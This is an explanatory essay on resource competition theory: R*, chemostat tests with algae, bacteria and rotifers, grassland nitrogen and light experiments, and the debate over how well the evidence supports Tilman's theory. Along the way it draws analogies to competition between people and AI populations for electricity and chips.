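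Holt gives an example from Newfoundland, where the arctic hare used to live in many wooded areas as well as on the tundra. After people introduced the snowshoe hare, lynx became much more numerous and the arctic hare retreated to the tundra, near boulder fields. MacArthur had cited the retreat as evidence of competition between the hares. Bergerud suggested instead that the snowshoe hares had fed a larger lynx population, which then drove the arctic hares out of the woods by preying on them. The evidence was circumstantial, and Holt did not rule out direct competition. But if Bergerud was right, the arrival of snowshoe hares would have removed most of the food in the woods for an animal that ate only arctic hares.

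Living resources can disappear completely, unlike seeds that keep falling from trees outside the habitat however many animals eat them. In Holt's model, a prey species survives only if its maximum growth rate exceeds the rate at which the predators that the other prey can support would catch it. A fishing fleet that earned most of its income from one abundant species could therefore eliminate a rarer one, along with any animal that ate only the rarer species.

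In competition between people and AI, an exclusive resource would be one that AI could use and people could not. People may already have been in A's position relative to wild animals, since they burn fossil fuels that no wild animal can eat.

### What could protect the weaker competitor

A larger supply of the shared resource can save B. If the supply of seeds rises from 10 to 30 while that of insects stays at 20, A alone leaves seeds at 3, and B can persist. In competition for a single resource, by contrast, extra supply only makes the winner more numerous. B is protected only while the supply of the shared resource stays ahead of the supply of A's other resource, so an AI population that kept adding its own energy sources could remove that protection.

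If seeds and insects renew at different speeds, their supply levels alone no longer determine the outcome. With supplies of 10 and 20, B survives if seeds renew more than about 2.3 times as fast as insects.

B is also safe if A stops using the shared resource when it becomes scarce. Suppose seeds and insects are in different places, and A feeds only where food is more abundant. Its growth then depends on the higher of the two levels instead of their sum. A never draws seeds below 5, because it cannot grow on less than 5 of either food. B can lower seeds to 2.5 while A lives on insects, and both persist. Tilman calls resources used this way switching resources, and Holt found that switching by predators also weakens apparent competition.

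Whether A switches depends on how easily it can use both resources. If seeds are mixed in among the insects, an animal that ignores them gives up food it could get with little effort. A machine population with its own reactors would have a similar reason to keep buying electricity from the public grid whenever it was cheap. Exclusive energy would make machines less of a threat if it replaced their use of the shared supply, but more of a threat if it let them expand while still using that supply.

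Ballyk considers it more realistic to assume that eating one food leaves an animal less time to eat another. This time limit does not necessarily protect B. If a seed takes A as long to handle as an insect, A eats both more slowly but in the same proportions. As long as A still breaks even when seeds and insects add up to 5, it leaves the same 1.67 seeds.

The location of resources can also determine which differences between species allow coexistence. Vincent et al. (1996) modelled species that differ in how efficiently they find food, handle it and convert it into offspring. When substitutable foods are mixed together, the species can coexist only if there is a trade-off in finding them, with each species better at finding a different food. When the foods are in separate places, a trade-off in any of the three abilities is enough.

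Finally, B might have an exclusive resource of its own. If B could live entirely on fruit that A cannot eat, it would survive no matter how few seeds A left, though its population would be smaller.

### When the exclusive resource is essential

A resource that only one competitor uses has a different effect if that competitor needs both it and the shared resource. Suppose A now stands for machines that need both electricity and chips, while B needs electricity but no chips. In made-up units, A needs at least 1 of electricity and 4 of chips, and uses them in equal amounts. B needs 2.5 of electricity. A would appear to be the stronger competitor if we considered only electricity, because it needs less.

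Suppose the supply is 10 units of electricity and 8 of chips. A uses 4 units of each, which reduces chips to 4 and stops A's growth. This leaves 6 units of electricity. B needs only 2.5, so it can increase until electricity falls to that level, and both persist. A could survive on less electricity than B, but the shortage of chips stops A's growth before it uses the electricity B needs.

The protection ends if the chip supply rises above 11.5. With a supply of 12, chips still limit A, but A uses 8 units of electricity and leaves only 2, which is too little for B. With a supply of 20, A grows until it has brought electricity down to 1, and B disappears. A bottleneck therefore protects B only if it stops A's growth while enough electricity remains for B.

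However, extra chips cannot make up for a high electricity requirement. If A needed 5 units of electricity instead of 1, no supply of chips would let it exclude B, because B could hold electricity at 2.5 and A would die out. A population can draw the shared resource below its own minimum if it has a substitute, as A did when it lived mostly on insects, but not if both resources are essential. Using R* to judge a threat therefore requires knowing whether the competitor's other resources replace the shared one or only complement it.

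### More than two competitors

In constant conditions, usually no more species can coexist at steady levels than there are limiting resources. A species' population holds steady only when resources are at levels where its growth equals its losses. On Tilman's graph of two resources, the zero-growth lines of two species can cross at a point, but a third species' line would pass through that point only by coincidence.

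A varied habitat can support more species than a uniform one. In Tilman's example, five species compete for two essential resources, and their rankings as competitors for one resource are the reverse of their rankings for the other. No single spot supports more than two of them indefinitely, but different pairs persist at different supply points, so all five can survive if the habitat includes a wide enough range of supply points. Variation between places does not have this effect when the resources are switching resources, and only two switching species can persist on two of them.

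The limit does not rule out coexistence between humans and AI, since two populations need only two limiting resources to coexist. Whether they would still depends on what each consumes and what the environment supplies.

The limit can also fail without any variation in the environment. According to Ballyk, Butler and Wolkowicz proved that two species competing for two essential resources always settle at steady numbers if their loss rates are equal and their growth always increases with the resource that limits it. With three or more resources, the numbers may never settle. Huisman and Weissing (1999), in *Biodiversity of Plankton by Species Oscillations and Chaos*, simulated algae competing for several essential nutrients in constant conditions. With three nutrients, species could replace one another in a repeating cycle, because each species, as it became common, depleted the nutrients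 in a way that favoured another. With five, the fluctuations could become chaotic, so tiny differences in starting numbers eventually led to very different populations. Because the resource levels kept changing, more species could persist than there were nutrients.

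## Laboratory experiments with bacteria, plankton and rotifers

Algae and bacteria divide within hours or days, so ecologists can follow competing populations for dozens of generations and repeat the experiment under different conditions. Much of the experimental evidence for resource competition theory comes from these organisms and from rotifers, microscopic animals that live in water and feed on algae.

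### The chemostat

Ecologists usually run such experiments in a chemostat, a stirred vessel that works like the flask described earlier, with a pump to keep the flow constant. The dilution rate, which is the fraction of the contents that the pump replaces per hour or day, sets the loss rate. In *Competition for light between phytoplankton species* (1999), Huisman, Jonker and colleagues used 1.6-litre vessels and pumped in about 24 millilitres an hour, which gave every species a loss rate of 0.36 a day.

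To find a species' R*, an experimenter can grow it alone in a chemostat until its numbers settle, then measure the nutrient left in the water. Another way is to measure growth at several nutrient levels over a few days, fit a curve and calculate R* from it. The experimenter then uses the R* values to predict the outcome of competition, and grows the species together to test the prediction. A more thorough test also adds a few cells of each species to an established population of the other, to check that an early start makes no difference.

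Competitive exclusion can take longer than the experiment. Suppose the loss rate is 0.36 a day and the losing species grows 10% too slowly to replace its losses. Its numbers then halve every 19 days and take about 109 days to fall to a fiftieth of where they started. If the experiment stops after a month, a slowly disappearing species can look like one that coexists. Sommer (1994) therefore identifies the losers by their net growth rates, which are still negative once the resource level has stabilized, while the winners' are zero.

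### Diatoms on phosphate and silicate

Tilman first tested the theory on the diatoms *Asterionella formosa* and *Cyclotella meneghiniana*, whose phosphate and silicate requirements are given in the previous section. He published the results in 1976, under the name Titman, and in 1977 in *Resource Competition between Planktonic Algae*. After measuring how each species grew on each nutrient, he ran 76 long-term experiments in which the two grew together at different ratios of silicate to phosphate.

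*Asterionella* dominated when phosphate limited both species, and *Cyclotella* dominated when silicate limited both. Both persisted when each was limited by a different nutrient. Changing the ratio of nutrients changed which species dominated, much as Tilman had calculated from cultures of each species alone, which is strong evidence that the species affected each other through the nutrients they consumed. He used two models, one based on the Monod curve and one in which cells store nutrients for later use, and their predictions were similar.

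In a larger set of experiments, reported in *Tests of Resource Competition Theory Using Four Species of Lake Michigan Algae*, Tilman (1981) grew four species in all six possible pairs. The outcomes often agreed with his graphical model, but according to *A density functional theory for ecology across scales*, some of them were transient, meaning that the populations were still changing when Tilman recorded them. Gornish, Lee and colleagues, in *Review of Competitive Hierarchies 2007-08*, noted that Tilman's article doesn't give the starting densities of the cells, which makes it harder to judge how far each competition had progressed.

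### Fast growth against low requirements

In many pairs of species, the one with the lower R* also grows faster, so if it wins, we can't tell which trait mattered. Hansen and Hubbell (1980), in *Single-Nutrient Microbial Competition*, separated the two traits by using bacteria that could not make the amino acid tryptophan and had to take it from the water. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* had the higher maximum growth rate, at 0.91 an hour against 0.81 for *Escherichia coli*. But *E. coli* needed only about a hundredth as much tryptophan to reach half its maximum rate. *E. coli* won, with an R* of 0.24 micrograms per litre against about 22 for *Pseudomonas*.

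Hansen and Hubbell also grew two strains of *E. coli* that reached half their maximum growth rates at the same level of tryptophan but had different maximum rates, 0.68 and 0.96 per hour. The faster strain therefore had the lower R*, and it won. They then added a small dose of an antibiotic that slowed only the faster strain, so that the two strains had the same R*, and both persisted for the rest of the experiment. R* correctly predicted all three results, whereas maximum growth rate would have predicted the wrong winner in the contest with *Pseudomonas*.

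The theory also predicts that a change in the loss rate can change which species wins, as with the two imaginary algae in the section on a single resource. Boraas, Seale and Horton (1990), in *Resource competition between two rotifer species (Brachionus rubens and B. calyciflorus)*, found this in a real pair. *B. calyciflorus* grew about 60% faster than *B. rubens* when food was abundant, but *B. rubens* grew faster when food was scarce. They therefore predicted that *B. calyciflorus* would win at high dilution rates and *B. rubens* at low ones. In the experiments, *B. calyciflorus* became dominant when the pump replaced the contents about every 34 hours, and *B. rubens* became dominant when replacement took about nine and a half days.

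Simple theory implies that the dilution rate at which the advantage switches between two competitors depends only on their growth curves, not on the inflow's nutrient concentration. Miyazaki found that in competing algae, the switch happened at a lower dilution rate when the inflow contained more ammonium. A simulation reproduced this result by assuming that when ammonium was scarce, cells left the vessel more slowly than the pump setting implied. If that explanation is right, the rule still holds, but the pump setting gave the wrong loss rate. Such errors would be much harder to notice outside a laboratory, where no pump sets the losses.

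### Animals with a choice of foods

Phosphate and silicate are essential resources, so the diatom experiments don't test the theory for foods that can replace one another. *Mechanistic resource competition theory applied to laboratory experiments with zooplankton* (Rothhaupt, 1988) tested it for such foods, using the same two rotifers and two species of algae. A graphical model correctly predicted the outcome in 11 of 12 cases. Rothhaupt described the work as the first to show that the approach applied to plant-eating zooplankton, the small drifting animals of lakes and seas.

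The two rotifers prefer food of different sizes. Rothhaupt (1990), in *Population growth rates of two closely related rotifer species*, measured how each grew alone on several algae and found that each had a food level at which its population stopped growing. This threshold, equivalent to R*, depended on the size and nutritional quality of the algae. The stronger competitor could therefore differ from one alga to another.

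*Resource Competition between Sympatric Sibling Rotifer Species* examined three closely related rotifer species from brackish ponds on Spain's Mediterranean coast. They replace one another as the seasons change, but can also live side by side for long periods. Larger rotifers did not clearly grow or feed better on larger algae, so size alone would not have been enough to predict which species would win.

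Rotifers also compete with cladocerans, small crustaceans that include water fleas. In *Competition between rotifers and cladocerans of different body sizes*, one species of rotifer persisted for eight weeks with each of two small cladocerans but excluded a third. Whenever a rotifer and a small cladoceran coexisted, at least one population was suppressed, probably because food was short. Competition can therefore greatly reduce a population without eliminating it, although eight weeks may be too short to rule out a slow decline.

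### Algae competing for light

Stirring spreads dissolved nutrients evenly, but it cannot do the same for light, because cells near the lamp shade those behind them. Huisman and colleagues therefore measured the light that came out of the far side of the vessel. As a population grows, it absorbs more light and less gets through, until growth only just replaces losses. The light that still gets through at that point is the species' critical light intensity, which corresponds to R*. The species with the lowest critical light intensity should outcompete the others.

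They grew two green algae and two cyanobacteria (photosynthetic bacteria) in vessels lit from one side at 60 micromoles of photons per square metre per second. Halving or doubling the nutrients did not change the final population of any species, while more light produced more cells, so light was the limiting resource. The table gives each species' critical intensity as measured at the end of its time growing alone and as calculated from a model fitted to its whole growth record.

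| Species | Measured critical light | Critical light from the model | Species it displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chlorella* | 2.75 | 1.80 | all three others |
| *Microcystis* | 2.85 | 2.30 | *Aphanizomenon*, *Scenedesmus* |
| *Aphanizomenon* | 2.44 | 2.64 | *Scenedesmus* |
| *Scenedesmus* | 6.49 | 5.71 | none |

All 11 competition experiments agreed with the model's ranking. In one, a few cells of *Chlorella* invaded an established population of *Scenedesmus*, and in another, a few cells of *Scenedesmus* failed to invade *Chlorella*. *Aphanizomenon* grew faster than *Microcystis* and built up a dense population before *Microcystis* displaced it. *Chlorella* got into that vessel by accident on day 67 and began to take over too. The model also predicted how quickly most of the populations would rise and fall, but its timing for *Microcystis* and *Aphanizomenon* was much less accurate.

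The directly measured values ranked *Aphanizomenon* first, which would have predicted the wrong winner in two of the six pairs. Huisman and colleagues think this happened because *Aphanizomenon* absorbs more green light than the others. It let less light through when alone, but some of the light it removed was of little use to its competitors. They also acknowledged that the model's better ranking might be a coincidence. Three closely matched species can finish in only six orders, so a random guess would be right one time in six. *Scenedesmus* is more convincing evidence for the theory, because both methods ranked it clearly last and it lost to every other species.

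*Chlorella*, a green alga, displaced both cyanobacteria, which also contradicted a common belief that cyanobacteria compete better for light than green algae because they use less energy for upkeep. Stirring carried every cell through bright and dim parts of the vessel, so no species could gain an advantage by staying nearest the lamp, as a tall plant can.

### Mixtures of wild plankton

Experiments with two or three chosen species leave out most of the variety in a lake or sea. For *Phytoplankton Competition along a Gradient of Dilution Rates* (1986), Ulrich Sommer put a whole natural community of algae from Lake Constance in chemostats to see which species would remain. With plenty of silicate relative to phosphorus, the diatom *Synedra acus* took over at all but the highest dilution rate. Without silicate, different species of green algae won at different dilution rates. The growth curves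 of the main species were consistent with these results, but their margins of error overlapped too much to predict the winner.

In *Green, bluegreen and diatom algae*, Tilman, Kiesling and colleagues (1986) drew on many experiments with natural mixtures of algae and concluded that certain diatoms are the best competitors for phosphorus in mid-latitude lakes.

Brauer, Stomp and Huisman (2012) extended Tilman's theory of competition for two nutrients by adding light as a third resource. More nutrients support a denser population, which casts more shade. Their theory therefore predicts that adding nutrients can change which species wins even if the ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus stays the same. Burson, Stomp and colleagues (2018), in *Competition for nutrients and light*, tested this with plankton from eight places along a 450-kilometre route through the North Sea. They mixed the samples, which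 contained 19 groups of species, and put the same mixture into seven chemostats with different supplies of nitrate and phosphate.

The communities settled after 20 to 75 days. By then, 15 of the 19 groups had disappeared from every vessel, including a large diatom that had made up a fifth of the original volume of plankton. The survivors were two small diatoms, a green alga and a cyanobacterium. As predicted, the mix of survivors changed when both nutrients increased in the same proportion. One diatom, *Nitzschia pusilla*, was among the most abundant species at the lowest nutrient supply but died out at the highest, where the green alga dominated and very little light passed through the water.

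However, the number of survivors contradicted the theory. It predicts that one species will exclude the rest when only one resource is limiting, but four species persisted where only nitrogen or only phosphorus ran short, and three where only light did. Burson and colleagues suggest that the survivors used different colours of light, which would make light several resources instead of one. In earlier experiments that they describe, a green cyanobacterium won in red light and a red one won in green light, but the two coexisted in white light. This explanation seems plausible for the vessel short of light. It is less convincing for the one short of phosphorus, where more than half of the light still passed through.

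Burson and colleagues report that four of their five predictions held, but that count overstates the theory's success. One of the four was mainly a check that each vessel ran short of the intended resource. Another allowed for stable coexistence, cycles, chaos or outcomes that depend on starting numbers, so hardly any result could have contradicted it. Burson and colleagues also inferred which species was the best competitor for each resource from which one became dominant, rather than measuring R* beforehand.

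All 19 groups came from the North Sea, where competition, tides, weather, grazing animals and viruses all affect them. The rapid loss of 15 groups suggests that exclusion is common when conditions are steady and grazers are absent, but not that the same species are about to disappear from the sea.

Gallego and Narwani (2022), in *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities*, kept natural communities short of nitrogen, phosphorus or light in large outdoor tanks for ten weeks and measured R* in 21 strains from seven species. R* predicted well which species became more or less common. But much of the agreement came from one green alga, *Desmodesmus armatus*, which did well in several treatments, so the result is weaker evidence than one might expect from 21 strains.

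### Changes in temperature

R* depends on temperature as well as species, as the reversal between *Asterionella* and *Synedra* at 20°C showed. The model in *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* correctly predicted the final outcome in many experiments between 8°C and 24°C, but only approximated the changes leading up to it.

Bestion, García‐Carreras and colleagues (2018), in *Metabolic traits predict the effects of warming on phytoplankton competition*, tried this on a larger scale. They measured how temperature affected growth and nutrient uptake in six freshwater species, then grew every pair together at different temperatures and nutrient levels. Their model correctly predicted the winner in 72% of the experiments, compared with about 50% expected by chance, so the measurements were useful but left many outcomes unexplained. *High predictability of direct competition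 between marine diatoms under different temperatures* reports more accurate predictions for marine species.

Stelzer points out that in rotifers, too, the threshold food level of a single species may change with temperature or the size of the food.

### Evolution of R*

Bernhardt, Kratina and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of competitive ability for essential resources*, tested how far R* can fall when a population evolves under scarcity. They kept populations of the green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* in chemostats for about 285 generations. Some populations were short of nitrogen, phosphorus or light, and others lived in salty water or in water that other algae had depleted. The team then measured how much of each resource the ancestors and their descendants needed.

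The results depended on which resource was scarce. R* for phosphorus fell by 43% to 85% in all five populations short of phosphorus. In the five populations short of nitrogen, R* for nitrogen fell in two, by 14% and 34%, stayed the same in two, and rose by 47% in the fifth. None of the populations in dim light came to need less light, and two came to need more. Scarcity therefore doesn't reliably produce a more efficient competitor, even over hundreds of generations.

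Edwards and colleagues found that, among species, a strength in one respect tends to come with a weakness in another. Bernhardt and colleagues looked for such trade-offs within *Chlamydomonas* and found none. A population that became better at competing for one resource was either better at competing for others too or not detectably different. They suggest that different abilities may depend on the same parts of the cell. The parts that capture light, for example, contain a lot of nitrogen, so using them more efficiently could reduce the need for both light and nitrogen. The populations may also have been far enough from their biological limits that trade-offs had not yet appeared.

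Four of the five ancestral populations descended from single cells, so they began with almost no genetic variation. Bernhardt and colleagues expected the fifth, which was diverse, to adapt more because it already contained variants for selection to act on, but it did not change more than the others.

Changes of this size could reverse a competition. In the earlier example, where alga A was losing to alga B for silicate, A could have survived by lowering its R* by 57%, well within the range that *Chlamydomonas* achieved for phosphorus. But A's million cells had only about 110 days to adapt, which is about 20 generations at A's slow growth rate, compared with 285 in the *Chlamydomonas* experiment. Evolution could still rescue A if most of the improvement came early, if the population was much larger, or if B left more silicate. For humans, 285 generations would take around 7,000 years.

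Bernhardt and colleagues used the new requirements and consumption rates to calculate how the populations would compete for nitrogen and phosphorus. They found that evolution had changed some of the predicted outcomes. These outcomes were calculated from the theory, not observed in competitions between the evolved algae.

### Competitors that can trade, store and fight

The chemostat experiments show that one population can eliminate another without attacking it, just by consuming what it needs, and that ecologists can often predict the winner. But the experimenter controls both the nutrient supply and the population losses. Unlike algae in a chemostat, people can look for new supplies, refuse to share the ones they own, and move elsewhere. They can also store food and fuel, trade, and fight over what is left. Companies that run AI systems can do most of these things too, so these abilities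 could help either side.

The standard test also involves growing each competitor alone. Nobody has seen AI systems and their hardware maintain themselves without people, so we cannot directly measure the lowest supply of electricity on which they could persist. Many records exist of people living without AI, but what those people needed depended on the technology they had. Rough estimates could still identify the stronger competitor if the two requirements were very different. *Scenedesmus* needed more than twice as much light as any of its three rivals, so even an imprecise measurement would have been enough to predict that it would lose.

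## Experiments with grassland plants, and reviews of all the tests

Plants are a harder test of resource competition theory than algae because they stay where they root, many live for years, and experimenters can't set their death rate with a pump, as they can with algae. Most of the long experiments come from Cedar Creek, a research reserve in Minnesota where nitrogen is the main limiting nutrient.

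### Four grasses on a nitrogen gradient

For *Competition Among Grasses Along a Nitrogen Gradient*, Wedin and Tilman (1993) grew four perennial grasses for five years, alone and in pairs. The species were little bluestem (*Schizachyrium scoparium*), Kentucky bluegrass (*Poa pratensis*), quackgrass (*Agropyron repens*) and rough bentgrass (*Agrostis scabra*). The soils ranged from pure sand to pure black soil, and some plots also received nitrogen fertiliser. Catford, Graham and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the experiment with Tilman in *Multiple Mechanisms Required to Predict Grass Community Composition*, and put total soil nitrogen at about 100 to 1,200 milligrams per kilogram. The plots were 75 centimetres square. A fence kept out grazing mammals, and the researchers pulled up any plants they had not sown.

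Wedin and Tilman grew each species alone, measured the nitrate and ammonium left in the soil, and used these levels as that species' R* for nitrogen. They began the competitions in three ways to see whether a head start mattered. They sowed both species together, sowed each species into a year-old stand of the other, or grew the two side by side and removed the divider after a year.

| Pair | Lower soil nitrate when alone | Result without fertiliser | Result with added nitrogen |
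|---|---|---|---|
| Bluestem and bluegrass | bluestem | bluestem displaced or greatly reduced bluegrass | depended on the start |
| Bluestem and quackgrass | bluestem | bluestem displaced or greatly reduced quackgrass | depended on the start |
| Quackgrass and bentgrass | quackgrass | quackgrass displaced or greatly reduced bentgrass | quackgrass displaced bentgrass |
| Bluegrass and quackgrass | no difference | neither displaced the other | depended on the start |

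Without fertiliser, nitrate levels predicted the result for all four pairs. In the three pairs with a clear winner, the same species won regardless of how the competition started. The R* rule predicts this outcome, which counts against the idea that established plants win by taking nitrogen before newcomers can reach it.

The predictions succeeded partly because they were based on nitrate. Ammonium would have given the wrong prediction for two of the four pairs. Quackgrass and bentgrass left similar amounts of ammonium, yet one displaced the other. Neither bluegrass nor quackgrass displaced the other in five years, although they left different amounts. With so few pairs, it is hard to rule out that nitrate did better partly by luck, although there are good biological reasons why plants might compete mainly for one form of nitrogen.

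The ranking is consistent with where the grasses grow when nobody chooses which species grow together. In the old field described in *Components of plant competition along an experimental gradient of nitrogen availability*, little bluestem dominated where nitrogen was scarce, bluegrass where it was intermediate, and quackgrass where it was plentiful.

Catford and colleagues asked how far competition for nitrogen could explain the result. They built a model that also included seed dispersal, growth rates, and differences in rooting depth, height and growing season. They switched its 11 components on and off in every combination and compared the predictions with what had grown in the mixed plots after six years. The full model explained 65% of the variation. An earlier model based on competition for soil nitrogen, also tested at Cedar Creek, explained 52%, though the two figures may not be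 strictly comparable.

R* appeared more often than most components in the best of the simpler models, but no component was essential. Good predictions needed at least three of the model's four groups of components, and any three worked almost equally well. R* was the most useful component for quackgrass and bentgrass, where nitrate had predicted a clear winner. Differences in root depth and height were more useful for quackgrass and bluegrass, where nitrate had predicted no winner. Bluegrass also tends to fail when grown alone, which makes its R* hard to measure. Knowing only each species' R* would therefore have given a reasonable idea of which grass would win, but a much poorer idea of how much of each would grow in a mixture.

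### Prairie plants over eleven years

Dybzinski and Tilman (2007), in *Resource use patterns predict long-term outcomes of plant competition*, ran a longer experiment and measured requirements for light as well as nitrate. They grew six perennial prairie species alone to find each one's R* for nitrate and I*, the equivalent for light. They also grew eight pairs together for 11 years.

In six pairs, one species had the lower requirement for both resources, and it excluded the other every time. Six random guesses would all be correct with a probability of 1 in 64, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because the same species appeared in several pairs. In the other two pairs, one species needed less nitrate and the other needed less light, and both persisted.

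The two coexisting pairs are weaker evidence than the six exclusions, because two species don't necessarily coexist when each has the advantage for a different resource. Dybzinski and Tilman say it is unclear whether resource competition alone kept both species alive.

Each of the six winners had the advantage in both resources, so the outcomes alone cannot be used to tell which resource mattered, but the speed of exclusion gives some indication. Exclusion was slower when the two species had similar requirements. Differences in R* affected its speed more in poor soils, while differences in I* affected it more in rich soils, where dense growth left little light. This pattern would be hard to explain if the winners had won because of some unrelated trait, such as resistance to disease.

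The conditions were unusually favourable to the theory. The soil was uniform, and the researchers sowed densely, watered regularly and kept disturbance and grazing low. Few of the pairs coexisted, but natural prairies contain many species, so something missing from the experiment must help species coexist there.

Tests elsewhere have mostly agreed. Yelenik, Colman and colleagues (2014), in *A Mechanistic Study of Plant and Microbial Controls over R*, for Nitrogen*, worked with 11 annual plants in a California pasture. In the same experiment, they and their co-workers had already found that the soil nitrogen left under each species grown alone was related to its competitive rank in a mixture. They then tested whether plants or soil microbes caused these differences in nitrogen. Soils held less available nitrogen where the plants contained more of it, while the microbial measurements showed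 no such relationship. The plants therefore seem to have lowered the nitrogen by taking it up, as the theory assumes.

But the plants grew for only one season. The nitrogen left after a few months shows how thoroughly a species depletes the soil, but it may differ from R*, the level at which the species' population would stop growing. Many field studies use depletion as a substitute for R* because a plant population can take many years to settle.

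Padilla, Mommer and colleagues (2013), in *Early Root Overproduction Not Triggered by Nutrients Decisive for Competitive Success Belowground*, report a case in which this substitute predicted the wrong winner. They grew a fescue grass and a plantain, separately and together. When each species grew alone, the fescue had 1.4 to 2.1 times the plantain's root density and reduced nitrate in the richer soil layer to a lower level, so Padilla and colleagues expected it to win. In the mixture, however, the plantain produced extra roots early on, before nutrients had run short, and suppressed the fescue. Forecasts based on growing a plant alone are unreliable if the plant behaves differently when it has a rival. The experiment does not show what would have happened over several generations, when the fescue's lower nitrate level might have mattered more.

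### Why light strains the rule

In Wedin and Tilman's fertilised plots, the grasses grew thickly and left a deep layer of dead leaves, so little light reached the ground. After five years, the results for three of the four pairs depended on how the competition had started. Little bluestem, which had won both of its competitions in unfertilised soil, lost biomass to both bluegrass and quackgrass. Wedin and Tilman could not rule out an advantage for plants that reach the light first.

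Established plants are affected by any nitrate shortage they create, but they largely avoid their own shade because their top leaves remain in full sun. The shade falls mainly on seedlings, including those of the established species.

Suppose the seedlings of two grasses both need 20% of full sunlight, and an established stand of either lets only 10% through. Then neither species can invade a stand of the other. Each stand can persist for years because old plants send up new shoots using reserves in their roots. Whichever species arrives first remains, even if the other would survive in slightly deeper shade.

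Dead leaves cause a further difficulty because they shade the ground without using the light for growth, so part of the harm to seedlings does not come from consumption. A plant whose leaves decay slowly can suppress seedlings more than its own use of light would suggest.

Yet I* helped to predict the outcomes in Dybzinski and Tilman's experiment, and differences in the species' initial abundance did not explain them. Time may explain this, since an early lead that still matters after five years may have disappeared after 11. Another possible explanation is that every winner in their six decisive pairs also needed less nitrate, so an advantage in competing for light never had to outweigh a disadvantage below ground. An experiment that reversed the order of arrival in heavily shaded plots and continued for decades could distinguish these explanations.

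### How many resources limit a meadow

Fertiliser experiments show which resources limit different plants in the same field. The oldest is the Park Grass experiment at Rothamsted in England, which began in 1856 on four hectares of old hay meadow. Most of the original 20 plots have received the same treatment ever since, either no fertiliser or some combination of nutrients. Staff cut the hay twice a year.

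Tilman, Tilman and colleagues (1999), in *Biological weed control via nutrient competition*, used the Park Grass records to study dandelions. Potassium fertiliser made dandelions 17 to 20 times as abundant in data from 1914 to 1976, and 4 to 7 times as abundant in data from the early 1990s. Lime also made them more abundant, but nitrogen and phosphorus had no consistent effect. In a greenhouse, a lack of potassium held back dandelions more than it held back any of five grasses common there.

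These results suggest that grasses suppress dandelions where potassium is scarce. Tilman and colleagues point out that fertilising such a meadow with nitrogen could eliminate dandelions indirectly, because the grasses would multiply and use up the potassium. But they had not tested this mechanism. The Park Grass experiment also predates modern statistics and has little replication, so they treated it mainly as a source of hypotheses.

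A plant's limiting resource can therefore differ from its neighbour's. In *Dominant Species Drive Biomass and Diversity Responses to Nutrient Inputs*, Fay found that it can also differ from what limits the whole community. Nitrogen and phosphorus together limited total plant growth, but adding potassium and micronutrients in the presence of nitrogen changed which species dominated. Fay argues that ecologists need to define limitation separately for different species or groups. An estimate of what limits total production can miss a shortage that determines which competitors survive.

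Tilman (1984), in *Plant dominance along an experimental nutrient gradient*, tried to vary two limiting nutrients. In an old field, nitrogen limited growth most, and magnesium seemed to become limiting once the plants had enough nitrogen. He ploughed up the vegetation and gave 36 plots different ratios of the two. By the second year, different species dominated different parts of the gradient, with rough bentgrass at the end that had the most nitrogen and least magnesium. But if one nutrient rises as the other falls, the species may be responding only to nitrogen. Two years is also long enough for fast colonists to spread but perhaps not for better competitors to displace them.

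More recent experiments have tested whether fertiliser reduces the number of species by reducing the number of limiting resources. If fertiliser makes nitrogen plentiful, nitrogen no longer limits growth, and species have one fewer way to coexist. If it also makes phosphorus and potassium plentiful, even fewer species should remain. Harpole and Tilman proposed this explanation for grasslands, and Harpole and colleagues developed it in 2016.

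The rival explanation is that fertilised plants grow taller and shade the others. Adding more nutrients can also produce more shade, so a decline in species as researchers add more nutrients fits both explanations.

*Trait‐Mediated Competition for Light Underpins Plant Diversity Loss Under Eutrophication* separates the two explanations by adding light beneath the canopy of fertilised grassland. The extra light restored lost diversity under several nutrient treatments. If the number of limiting resources controlled diversity, the light should have reduced diversity further by removing another shortage. Soil acidity did not change and metals did not build up, so neither explained the losses. The result favours shade as the explanation, but lamps under the canopy mainly help the short plants that were losing, so they are not equivalent to a larger supply of light for all the plants.

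Other sites give mixed results. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the mechanisms behind niche dimensionality and light-driving species diversity*, added different numbers of resources to an alpine meadow on the Qinghai-Tibet Plateau for six years. They found that adding more resources and a lack of light both reduced diversity. In the Inner Mongolian steppe, *Responses in species diversity in the Hulunbuir grassland to phosphorus addition* reports that extra phosphorus increased species losses where nitrogen was plentiful. Where nitrogen was scarce, it made little difference compared with unfertilised plots. That fits the rule for essential resources. The same study attributes the losses mainly to acidified soil and to dominant species becoming more dominant, so the number of limiting resources seems to be one cause among several.

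### The dispute over the whole record

Individual experiments can support a theory even when the literature as a whole does not, especially if researchers notice the successes more than the failures. In 2005 a group led by the ecologist Thomas Miller reviewed the evidence in *The American Naturalist*. *Evaluating support for the resource-ratio hypothesis* (Miller, Burns and colleagues, 2007) later reported that the group had examined 1,333 papers that cited Tilman's 1980 article or 1982 book. The group judged only 42 tests to be well designed, and 31 of these supported the theory.

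| Prediction | Tests accepted | Supportive |
|---|---|---|
| The species with the lowest R* wins | 13 | 8 |
| The ratio of supplied resources determines which species dominates | 16 | 13 |
| All other predictions | 13 | 10 |
| Total | 42 | 31 |

Of the 42 tests, 74% supported the theory, but only 62% of the tests of its R* rule did. Only five of the 42 concerned organisms on land, and only four were field experiments.

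Wilson, Spijkerman and Huisman disputed the count for the R* rule in *Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R* Concept?* (2007). They reread the 13 papers and concluded that 12 supported the rule. They considered the other unsuitable as a test because its conditions did not meet the theory's assumptions. They also pointed to many more supportive experiments with microbes and aquatic organisms that the review had not included.

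If their reading is right, the share of suitable tests that support the R* rule rises from 62% to 100%. Across all predictions, counting each paper as one test, 35 of 41 tests (85%) then support the theory. Excluding tests that break a theory's assumptions can make the theory impossible to refute, but only one paper is excluded here for that reason. Most of the change comes from four papers that the two groups interpreted in opposite ways. Wilson and colleagues knew some of those studies well, which probably helped them interpret the results but also made them less detached. Huisman had run some of the best-known tests of the theory with algae.

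In their reply, Miller and colleagues repeated their main conclusions that most well-conducted tests supported the theory, but that there were few such tests, and most used algae or other photosynthetic organisms from fresh water, grown in laboratories or small artificial ecosystems. They added that several predictions, particularly those about supply and consumption rates, had been tested too few times to generalise. These points hold even if Wilson and colleagues were right about all 13 papers.

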